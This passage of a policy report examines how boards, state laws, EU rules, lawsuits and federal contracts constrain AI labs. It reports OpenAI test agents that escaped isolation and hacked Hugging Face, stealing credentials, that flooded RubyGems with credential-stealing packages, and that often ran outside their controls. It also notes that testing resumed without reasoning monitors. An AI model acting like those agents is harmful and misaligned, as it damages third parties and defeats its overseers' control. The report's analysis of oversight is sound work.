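Not For Private Gain, which reports the testimony, points out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee made these requests. If the committee made them before October 2025, they show that it could affect releases without the agreements. The company's lack of resistance could mean either that it respects the committee's authority or that the committee never asked for a costly delay.

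In July 2026, OpenAI's safety procedures failed in a way the committee might have prevented. The company was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human help. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They ran code on its servers and stole internal credentials.

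OpenAI's staff had earlier chances to stop the test. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to it but advised that it didn't need to end. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company repaired the server and resumed testing three days later, without the software that normally monitors the agents' reasoning.

The committee oversees safety in both the development and release of models, so these decisions fell within its authority. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs. The committee's power to halt a project is of little use if nobody tells it about a danger in time. OpenAI has since assigned the committee to oversee its investigation of the attack.

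Kolter and his colleagues are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them oversee the company, though it had hired several people to help with grants and general operations. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreements, claims that the California memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff the committee properly.

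Under the memorandum, OpenAI must supply the staff and resources that its nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board decides if the two disagree. But the memorandum sets no minimum, so if the nonprofit's directors never ask for staff, the company can comply without providing any.

The directors also have to decide what the mission requires. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. The company's tax filing for 2024 no longer described its aim as AI that "safely" benefits humanity, as a scholar of nonprofit governance noticed in The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*.

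The remaining words are broad, and that matters more than the missing one. OpenAI has suggested that releasing AI widely is one of the better ways to make it safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director who believes this could ignore profits and still vote for a quick release.

### Was the new director the bare minimum?

The nonprofit had a year to ensure that a second director, besides Kolter, served only on its own board. On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano. From 2017 to 2021, he led OpenAI's research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems act as people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing AI models.

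*OpenAI Report Card* calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum, because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on the company's board. It also suggests that OpenAI wanted good publicity after the Hugging Face attack. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, describes Christiano as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and says the attorneys general helped strengthen its governance.

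The critics are right that OpenAI added no more separate directors than it had promised, and the other nine directors can easily outvote Christiano and Kolter. But the agreements would have let OpenAI appoint a sympathetic director with no knowledge of AI safety, and it instead chose a researcher who takes the possibility of catastrophe seriously. Christiano also joined the safety committee, where one expert may have more influence than on the full board.

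The agreements probably led OpenAI to keep Christiano off the company's board, though he can attend its meetings without a vote. OpenAI had appointed two other directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, in July 2026 and put them on both boards, which suggests it wouldn't have treated Christiano differently without a requirement to do so. The Hugging Face attack may have influenced whom it chose.

### What California can find out

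Under the California memorandum, OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and some of the nonprofit's directors must be available twice a year. OpenAI must give him 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to certain changes, such as a new mission or new owners for the company. He can hire experts to review those changes at the nonprofit's expense.

Bonta apparently did not learn enough about the Hugging Face attack through that access. He opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes this as part of a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information (*California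 attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His complaint accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, which quotes the news site CyberScoop. His office also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents.

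OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and published detailed reports on the attack (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a problem every major lab had identified. No court has tested the allegations.

Bonta's view of OpenAI seems to have changed a great deal. In October 2025 he said the concessions he had secured would ensure that safety was a priority (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). A year later he blamed the attack on a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He had an interest in both statements, since he was first defending a deal he had negotiated and then trying to win a lawsuit.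 But if the second statement is correct, the agreement did not make safety a priority as he had said it would.

In the lawsuit, Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair business practices. He wants a judge to order the company to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he considers dangerous. If he wins such an order, or OpenAI settles on similar terms, a court will have direct authority over a lab's safety practices. That would be much closer to a police consent decree than the 2025 memorandum is.

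The memorandum has no end date, but the arrangements it protects could still end. The nonprofit controls the company only while it holds a special class of shares, and its board may decide to give them up. Bonta would presumably get 21 days' notice of such a decision, which is enough time to go to court but not to repeat a review that took more than a year. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the nonprofit's powers will survive the sale.

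### California's law and OpenAI's two frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it, though the companies mostly decide what to promise in it.

OpenAI was already publishing such a document, its Preparedness Framework, which it last updated in April 2025, five months before California's governor signed SB 53. The law's change for OpenAI was therefore to make breaking a published framework punishable.

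Judging a lab by whether it follows its own framework gives it a reason to promise less. Suppose one lab promises to run ten tests on each new model and completes eight, while another promises five and completes all five. The first lab broke its framework even though it ran more tests.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for models with strong hacking skills. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

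In May OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and with a European code of practice. Not For Private Gain compared the two documents and called the new one weaker. The Midas Project found that the new one goes further in one respect, by covering loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
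|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the most dangerous capability level | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with outside evaluators | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Who judges risks and safeguards | A named internal advisory group | No such assignment |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |
| Loss of control | No assessment | An assessment and a risk rating |

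The new framework could let OpenAI drop commitments that appear only in its older Preparedness Framework without breaking SB 53. It isn't clear that OpenAI intended this. It has to satisfy regulators in both California and Europe, which is an ordinary reason to write one document for both, and it says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

### The missing risk ratings

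In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its new framework too. The company had promised to rate each new model from one to three in four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the company published no ratings for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

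OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53. It had published evaluations of these models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra's hacking ability at the highest level. Unlike the usual form of paper compliance, this involved real safety work. OpenAI's staff seem to have followed the framework they were used to and neglected at least part of the one written for regulators.

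The older evaluations can't replace everything that was missing, because they include no assessment of loss of control, the danger the Hugging Face attack had just made prominent. OpenAI may have assigned the ratings internally without publishing them, but outsiders would have no way to know.

Nolan and Forlini report that violations carry fines of up to $1 million each, depending on severity. If a court counted each of the three releases as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. By comparison, SoftBank alone completed a $41 billion investment in the company two months after the 2025 restructuring. Fines of that size are unlikely to affect a release decision unless they also bring bad publicity or stricter regulation.

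So far, the February and September allegations show that outsiders can use a published framework to check a lab's conduct, but not that the state will act on what they find. Bonta's November lawsuit may not settle that question, because its reported claims concern public nuisance and unfair business practices.

New York and Illinois have also passed laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no compliance record to assess yet. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of AI developers. An auditor with access to a lab's internal records could find out whether the lab had rated a model without publishing the result, something the Midas Project could not determine.

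### Which incidents must labs report?

SB 53 also requires labs to report "critical safety incidents" to California's emergency office. But the law may not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, according to recommendations published alongside the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

Three of the law's four kinds of incident require physical harm or enormous damage. A lab has to report the theft of a powerful model, for example, only if it leads to death or injury. Another kind covers catastrophes, with a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the lab has to judge for itself.

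The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Public information doesn't show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was that large. Even when a lab reports an incident, SB 53 gives the emergency office no power to order a technical investigation.

Large labs must also send the office quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could reveal dangers before an accident happens. But they cover only the assessments a lab chooses to carry out, so a lab that looks less carefully for problems will have less to report.

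California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has since ordered officials to recommend a broader definition of reportable incidents. OpenAI has also asked him to strengthen SB 53 with independent audits and controls for shutting models down, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. A lab that already plans to take these measures has a reason to want its competitors to take them too.

### Reports to the European Union

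The EU AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than California could collect under SB 53 for a few violations.

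OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, which may be the best example so far of a lab following an incident-reporting law. But OpenAI would have found it very hard to keep the attack from regulators, because Hugging Face had announced it publicly and gone to law enforcement before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

A less prominent incident is a better test. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The Institute for Law & AI says OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported the June breach of an Australian government health website.

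OpenAI may have believed that it had no duty to report the RubyGems incident. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious injury, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of certain fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawyers generally take "property" to mean physical objects, so an attack that damages only software might not count.

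The Commission has tried to close this gap. Its guidelines and the code of practice that OpenAI signed both count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Neither document binds companies or courts, though the Commission intends to follow its guidelines when it enforces the Act. A company could therefore read the law narrowly and not report such a breach, but it would risk a dispute with its regulator.

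It is also uncertain how far the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The Hugging Face attack involved an internal model that OpenAI didn't intend to release and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released on 9 July, during the incident. Because one of the models had been released, the AI Office had a stronger claim to a report. If an attack involved only internal models, a lab could argue that it had no duty to report it to the Office, even if the models had broken into European computers.

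Timing may also have mattered, because the Commission couldn't fine companies under these rules until August 2026, three months after the RubyGems incident. Labs may report more now that they face a penalty. The AI Office can also ask for information that labs don't volunteer. It has requested information from labs, and in October 2026 it followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

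### A voluntary accord and a mandatory request

The US government has taken a less formal approach. On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord at the White House that committed their companies to "robust internal controls". President Trump called it morally binding, but CBS News describes the standards as voluntary. At the event, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

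The Accord isn't an external mandate like a court order or a law, because a company can ignore it without breaking any law. But according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz, the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. An independent committee will assess whether they are keeping to the Accord, and they want it to meet by 31 January 2027.

On 16 November, about six weeks before the first deadline, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

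The Accord probably wasn't the main reason OpenAI announced outside assessments. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside assessors earlier in September to match a commitment by Anthropic. The announcement also came on the day California sued OpenAI, after months of criticism over the Hugging Face attack. With so many pressures, nobody can say how much the Accord added. The assessments are also a pilot, so OpenAI could end them without abandoning an established practice.

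In October the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had set up that month to coordinate AI policy, told AI companies to report and fix security incidents as a matter of national security. The administration described the demand as compulsory, but according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the task force's statement did not mention any penalties or means of enforcement. The task force's leaders later warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated".

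The October demand followed a report from Anthropic, which told the State Department on 8 October that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website, one in May and 19 in August. OpenAI had revealed in September that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with websites run by two federal agencies. Both disclosures came before the demand, so they can't count as effects of it. Any effect would have to show up as faster or fuller reports. Anthropic reported the first visa application about five months after the model submitted it, although it isn't clear when the company discovered it.

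The task force may yet turn its demand into a working system. One of its leaders, Emil Michael, is to build a system through which labs can warn the government about breaches and hacks. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its members discussed no new laws or rules.

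Labs may cooperate even without a stated penalty, because the government can harm them in other ways. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over consumer protection, and the Defense Department excluded Anthropic from parts of its supply chain in March 2026 after a contract dispute. A lab might reasonably fear that hiding an incident would worsen its next dispute with the government.

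The voluntary Accord may still be easier to check than the compulsory requirement to report incidents. A journalist can find out whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab has reported every incident, because the lab may be the only one that knows what happened.

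## What have lawsuits and contract terms changed inside AI labs so far?

Chatbot companies have added protections for teenagers after families sued them, but these changes also followed press coverage, new laws and questions from regulators. Where companies have settled, they have kept the terms private, so outsiders can't tell what the companies must keep doing. The US government has used contract terms to demand more information about AI models, but also fewer limits on how it can use them.

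### Character.AI and its younger users

Character.AI, which runs an app where people talk to invented characters, faced the first prominent lawsuit over a chatbot and a child's death, though it isn't a frontier lab. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship, according to a 2025 report by KPUG, a radio station.

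| Date | Outside pressure | What Character.AI did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Announces more protections for minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | Announces a separate model for teenagers and plans parental controls |
| April 2025 | Common Sense Media, a group that reviews children's media and technology, says under-18s should not use the app | |
| May 2025 | A federal judge lets most of Garcia's claims go ahead | |
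| September 2025 | The FTC asks seven companies about chatbots and minors | |
| October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots, and two senators propose banning them for minors | Says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November |
| January 2026 | | Agrees to settle with Garcia and other families |

Character.AI responded quickly to the first two suits, but teenagers could still hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), based on tests run with specialists from Stanford's medical school, concluded that the app and others like it posed an unacceptable risk to minors. Character.AI ended open-ended conversations for teenagers 13 months after Garcia sued, before any trial.

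Its announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators. The lawsuits could still have been a cause, because a defendant has reason not to say that a plaintiff forced it to act. Garcia's suit had also generated much of the publicity, and she testified to a Senate subcommittee the month before the announcement. The lawsuit may therefore have worked largely by attracting the attention of reporters and legislators, rather than through a court order.

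Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant that had licensed its technology, did not disclose the terms of their January 2026 settlement. The agreement may require Character.AI to keep its age limit, but only the parties would know, and no public monitor checks compliance. If it doesn't, the company could reopen the chats to minors without breaching the agreement, though new laws and the fear of more lawsuits might deter it. In employment cases, settlements that required new practices had better results than those with large payments, but outsiders can't tell which kind this one resembles.

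### OpenAI's parental controls

On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI had released the model too quickly. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. On the day of the suit, it published a post acknowledging that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It also said it would introduce parental controls, which it launched about a month later.

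A month is a short time to design, build and test such a feature, so OpenAI had probably started work before the Raines sued. The suit explains the speed of the launch better than it explains the idea. Newspapers also covered the case heavily from the first day, and the FTC sent its questions to OpenAI two weeks later.

In a roughly comparable case, Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. About two weeks later, Meta said it was training the chatbots to avoid such conversations with teenagers. The immediate pressure came from the report and a senator's inquiry, which suggests bad publicity can produce a quick announcement without a new lawsuit. But Meta was already fighting many lawsuits over its social media apps, so its managers had reason to worry about more.

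OpenAI went further in 2026. In January it said it would use software to estimate users' ages and automatically give minors a more restricted service. On 18 August it announced ChatGPT for Teens, which adds settings and safeguards to accounts it believes belong to people aged 13 to 17. Florida had sued the company in June, and families had brought dozens of private suits.

But some of the new features resemble duties in California's 2025 law. For example, ChatGPT for Teens can remind users to take a break, and the law requires companion chatbots to do so at least every three hours for users known to be minors. It isn't clear whether ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, but OpenAI may have added the reminders in case it does. The law is therefore as plausible a cause of that feature as any lawsuit.

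### What independent testers found

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched the teen version. Its testers used teen accounts between 13 July and 17 August 2026, then repeated the same prompts on similar accounts between 25 August and 28 September, sending more than 4,000 prompts in all. The institute's report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, published on 7 October, rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18.

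Three psychiatrists decided in advance which of 390 mental health prompts should lead ChatGPT to recommend outside help, and chose 201. The table shows how often ChatGPT gave each type of response to those prompts.

| Response | Before the teen version | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Recommended a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Offered any outside resource, including a hotline or professional | 77% | 74% |
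| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as advice to act immediately | 88% | 78% |

ChatGPT did miss more than a quarter of the referrals it should have made, as the institute complained, but it had missed 23% before the launch. The difference of three percentage points is about six of 201 prompts and could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is harder to dismiss. On prompts about depression, ChatGPT named a hotline 63% of the time before the launch and 3% after it. On suicide and self-harm, the rate fell from 88% to 77%, though on substance use it rose from 4% to 58%.

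Other protections worked, and ChatGPT generally refused to give instructions for self-harm or take part in romantic or sexual role-play. The institute's reviewers also judged much of its advice clinically sound, and in some areas better than before.

The sharpest disagreement was over parental alerts. Testers created more than a dozen teen accounts, linked them to parent accounts, and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but no alerts arrived. OpenAI replied that alerts can work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours. The institute then found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than that and others for longer. It stood by its conclusion but did not say how many accounts were in each group, so readers can't tell how much of the test OpenAI's objection undermines.

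The institute received four alerts on accounts that testers had used for weeks. The two before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The two after the launch arrived within an hour, OpenAI's target. OpenAI may have made its alerts faster, but four alerts are too few to be sure. An OpenAI executive told Engadget that staff review all flagged content before the company notifies a parent, so the delay depends partly on how many reviewers OpenAI employs (*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, Engadget).

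OpenAI also objected to the test of its age estimates. Testers with accounts registered to 19-year-olds sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, sometimes saying they were 13, and OpenAI never moved them to the teen version. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it can take up to two weeks to decide, so the test was too short to show whether the company would have identified them by then. Still, the result shows that a child who gives a false age may use the adult version for at least a week, although OpenAI says it adds some protections in the meantime.

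Some of the disagreement is about what OpenAI promised. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats begin in a tutoring mode, but teenagers can easily leave it. The institute calls this a failure, while OpenAI told Fried that it had designed the feature to be flexible. With the tutoring mode off, ChatGPT usually suggested using it, but then completed the homework in all 80 tests. Before the launch, it had completed the homework in about 80% of tests.

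The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of tests, so the teen settings may not have caused the differences. It also did not measure how often its reviewers agreed. It receives money from AI companies and, according to Engadget, from the OpenAI Foundation. This funding gives it a reason to be lenient towards OpenAI, which makes its harsh verdict more credible, but it also campaigns for stricter protections.

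Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT a moderate risk in mid-2025, a high risk that October and unacceptable in 2026. Its tests became more demanding over the same period, so the ratings don't show that ChatGPT became more dangerous. The before-and-after comparison is better evidence, and its results are mixed. OpenAI added real features after more than a year of pressure, but some did not reliably do what a parent would expect. OpenAI also announced alerts about eating disorders on 18 August that weren't available until 10 September.

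### How many states have sued, and for what?

At least ten states have sued OpenAI. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed together on 14 October 2026, each in its own courts. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, still counted eight states in that group in December. Florida had sued in June, and California sued separately on 16 November, as the Associated Press reported. Some reports give the total as eight because they count only the October suits, while others add Florida's and give nine.

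The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some people to harm themselves or others. They also allege that the company misled the public about its safety testing. OpenAI says it has built protections for young users that many competing products lack, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states have not proved their allegations in court.

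| Plaintiff | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Florida | No new models until a third party has approved safety guardrails; no minors on ChatGPT; no claims that it is safe or reliable |
| The eight states | Changes to how ChatGPT treats young users, civil penalties, damages and the recovery of profits; no self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they share human values |
| California | Changes to how OpenAI works; the recovery of profits from practices the state considers dangerous |
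| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | No unauthorised access to other people's computers; no unfair business practices that threaten serious public harm |
| A group of nonprofits | A freeze on the development of advanced AI at five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic |

Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports the eight states' requests. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* adds that some of the states also want OpenAI to delete personal information it allegedly collected unlawfully from minors. Florida's list is from *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026) in The Blaze, a conservative news outlet that supports the request. Atkins (2026) reports the nonprofits' suit in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*.

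If a court granted these requests, OpenAI could pay the damages once and carry on as before, whereas a court order would bind it until a judge lifted it. But an order needs terms that someone can check. Researchers have no accepted test of whether an AI model shares human values, so the states' proposed limit on self-improving models would probably lead to an argument each time OpenAI trained one. A rule that ChatGPT must name a crisis hotline in certain conversations would be much easier to enforce, since anyone could repeat the institute's tests.

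Florida's request for outside approval comes closest to asking for a monitor. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed the request on 28 September. A month later, *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* in the Hindustan Times described it but didn't mention a ruling. A Florida judge may be reluctant to decide which models a California company can develop, particularly as a temporary measure before trial.

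OpenAI will probably argue that the states are suing over a product it has already changed. All the incidents and findings in the states' complaints may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced the teen version, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states doubt the current version is any safer, and the institute's report gives them some support. The October suits can't have caused the August launch, though OpenAI may have acted partly because it expected more states to sue.

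The effects of new laws and lawsuits are also hard to separate. Nebraska's suit relies partly on the state's Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to the Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. If OpenAI changes its product to settle that case, both the law and the suit will have contributed.

A recent settlement with Meta suggests what the states could win. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by nearly every state. It then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, and OpenAI says any policies the states want should apply to the whole industry. These calls for industry-wide rules may be a way to avoid new obligations, but a company would gain less by dropping the protections later if its rivals had to bear the same costs.

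The eight states have less bargaining power than the 42 attorneys general in the 2023 litigation against Meta. Private plaintiffs have not yet established whether AI labs can be held liable. On 25 November OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that established law does not recognise such claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

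### The suit over Hugging Face

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. LASST says that, to its knowledge, it has not been hacked in this way itself. *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (California Political Review, 2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not. OpenAI accepts that the incident was serious but says the lawsuit is "completely without merit".

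LASST must first show that it has the right to sue, because California's Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. The group says it had to divert staff and resources from its normal work to explain the attack to regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. Money spent on the lawsuit itself doesn't count as a loss.

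If LASST wins, a judge can order OpenAI to change its conduct but can't award damages under that law. The group wants an order barring OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The word "knowingly" could limit the order's effect, because OpenAI did not realise its agents were attacking Hugging Face until after Hugging Face announced the breach.

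LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff either knew about the access or deliberately avoided finding out. Zheng (2026), a Chinese law professor, writes in the commentary *美国前沿模型面临“安全执法”* that OpenAI has reported that an internal team noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. The people who handled the problems in early July did not know the full history. A court would have to decide whether a company knows something when one team has seen the warning signs and another makes the decisions. Police departments had a similar problem when city lawyers did not share evidence from lawsuits with them.

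A court order about how OpenAI runs its tests would avoid some of this difficulty, because the company could comply by checking that agents are properly isolated before each test, whether or not anyone foresees an attack. LASST has asked the court to stop unfair practices in general and told reporters that it wants safer development methods, but a judge would have to turn these aims into specific duties.

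Lotz notes that a law California passed in 2025 prevents OpenAI from defending itself simply by saying that its agents acted on their own. Plaintiffs still have to prove the rest of their case, but the law makes it harder for a company to avoid paying for harm by arguing that no employee chose to cause it.

### The FTC's demands

The FTC is investigating whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have harmed or misled consumers. It sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-October 2026, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The agency wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and information about privacy policies. It reportedly also plans to question the companies' top executives.

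The agency began its investigation before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, according to a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express. The attack may have later broadened or sped up the investigation.

Under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the FTC has to show that a company deceived consumers in a way that mattered to their choices, or caused them substantial harm they could not reasonably avoid. The Hugging Face attack isn't an obvious fit, because its direct victim was another company. Zheng describes OpenAI's admission that 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users ended up outside its systems, and the FTC may have an easier case there.

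An FTC order could affect OpenAI or Anthropic for much longer than a damages payment would. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5, so it often negotiates an order that lasts 20 years and seeks penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook's 2012 order shows that compliance checks can be weak while an order is in force. By late October the FTC had announced no findings or penalties against any of the AI companies.

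The investigation could also affect the labs' outside testers. Zheng reports that the FTC plans to demand information from METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI and Anthropic have asked to examine safety incidents. Labs may share less with such groups if they expect investigators to obtain the information. But a lab would also find it harder to keep an embarrassing result quiet.

In November the Justice Department announced a task force that will coordinate its AI cases and write guidance on evaluating companies' compliance measures, according to the National Law Review. That guidance may shape how officials judge the labs' safety work. If prosecutors give credit for written policies without checking whether staff follow them, they could encourage the kind of paper compliance that Edelman found judges accepting from employers.

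### What federal buyers require

The US government can also influence labs as a customer. In April 2025 OMB, the White House budget office, told agencies to write contracts that protect government data and let officials test and monitor high-impact AI systems. Suppliers can't train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its consent.

In December 2025 OMB added contract terms for large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The models must answer factual questions truthfully and must not favour particular ideologies. Suppliers must give agencies an acceptable use policy, documentation on the model and a way to report problems. The largest labs already published most of this information, so the terms probably changed little inside those labs. The main difference is that a supplier can lose its contract if its model breaks the terms, and may have to pay to replace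 the model.

Other terms push labs to give up control over how their models are used. In its January 2026 strategy, the defence department told officials to add wording to AI contracts allowing any lawful use. In March the General Services Administration, which buys technology for many federal agencies, proposed a similar clause for civilian contracts. Suppliers would have to let the government use their models for any lawful purpose, and could not make their models refuse requests because of company policy.

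Such a clause doesn't allow the government to break the law, and agencies reasonably worry that a supplier might switch off a system they depend on. But some of a lab's safeguards go beyond what the law requires. A model that refuses to help identify protesters from photographs, for example, might be refusing something an agency could lawfully do.

### Anthropic and the defence department

In July 2025, Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the defence department. The department later insisted on the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

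Defence officials said they had no plans for unlawful surveillance, that existing law and military policy already restricted both uses, and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. Anthropic replied that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI could do, and that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons. Both sides had a serious argument, because an elected government is accountable for its military decisions in a way that a company isn't, and the company knows more about how its models fail.

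The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept. When it refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label officials had mainly used for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. The department formalised the designation in March.

Anthropic sued. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the president's instruction and one version of the designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public statements. But on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law. The rulings left Anthropic shut out of defence contracts, while other agencies could use its models. Both were preliminary and did not decide whether the government had acted lawfully.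 The company still worked with the administration on other matters, and signed the White House Accord in September.

The dispute is a rare case of a lab keeping a limit on its models under heavy pressure to remove it. Even if Anthropic had received the contract's full $200 million in one year, that would have been about 1.4% of the $14 billion annual revenue rate the company reported in February 2026. The supply-chain designation could have cost it far more by driving away other defence contractors. But the refusal also brought Anthropic favourable publicity, and Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States that weekend.

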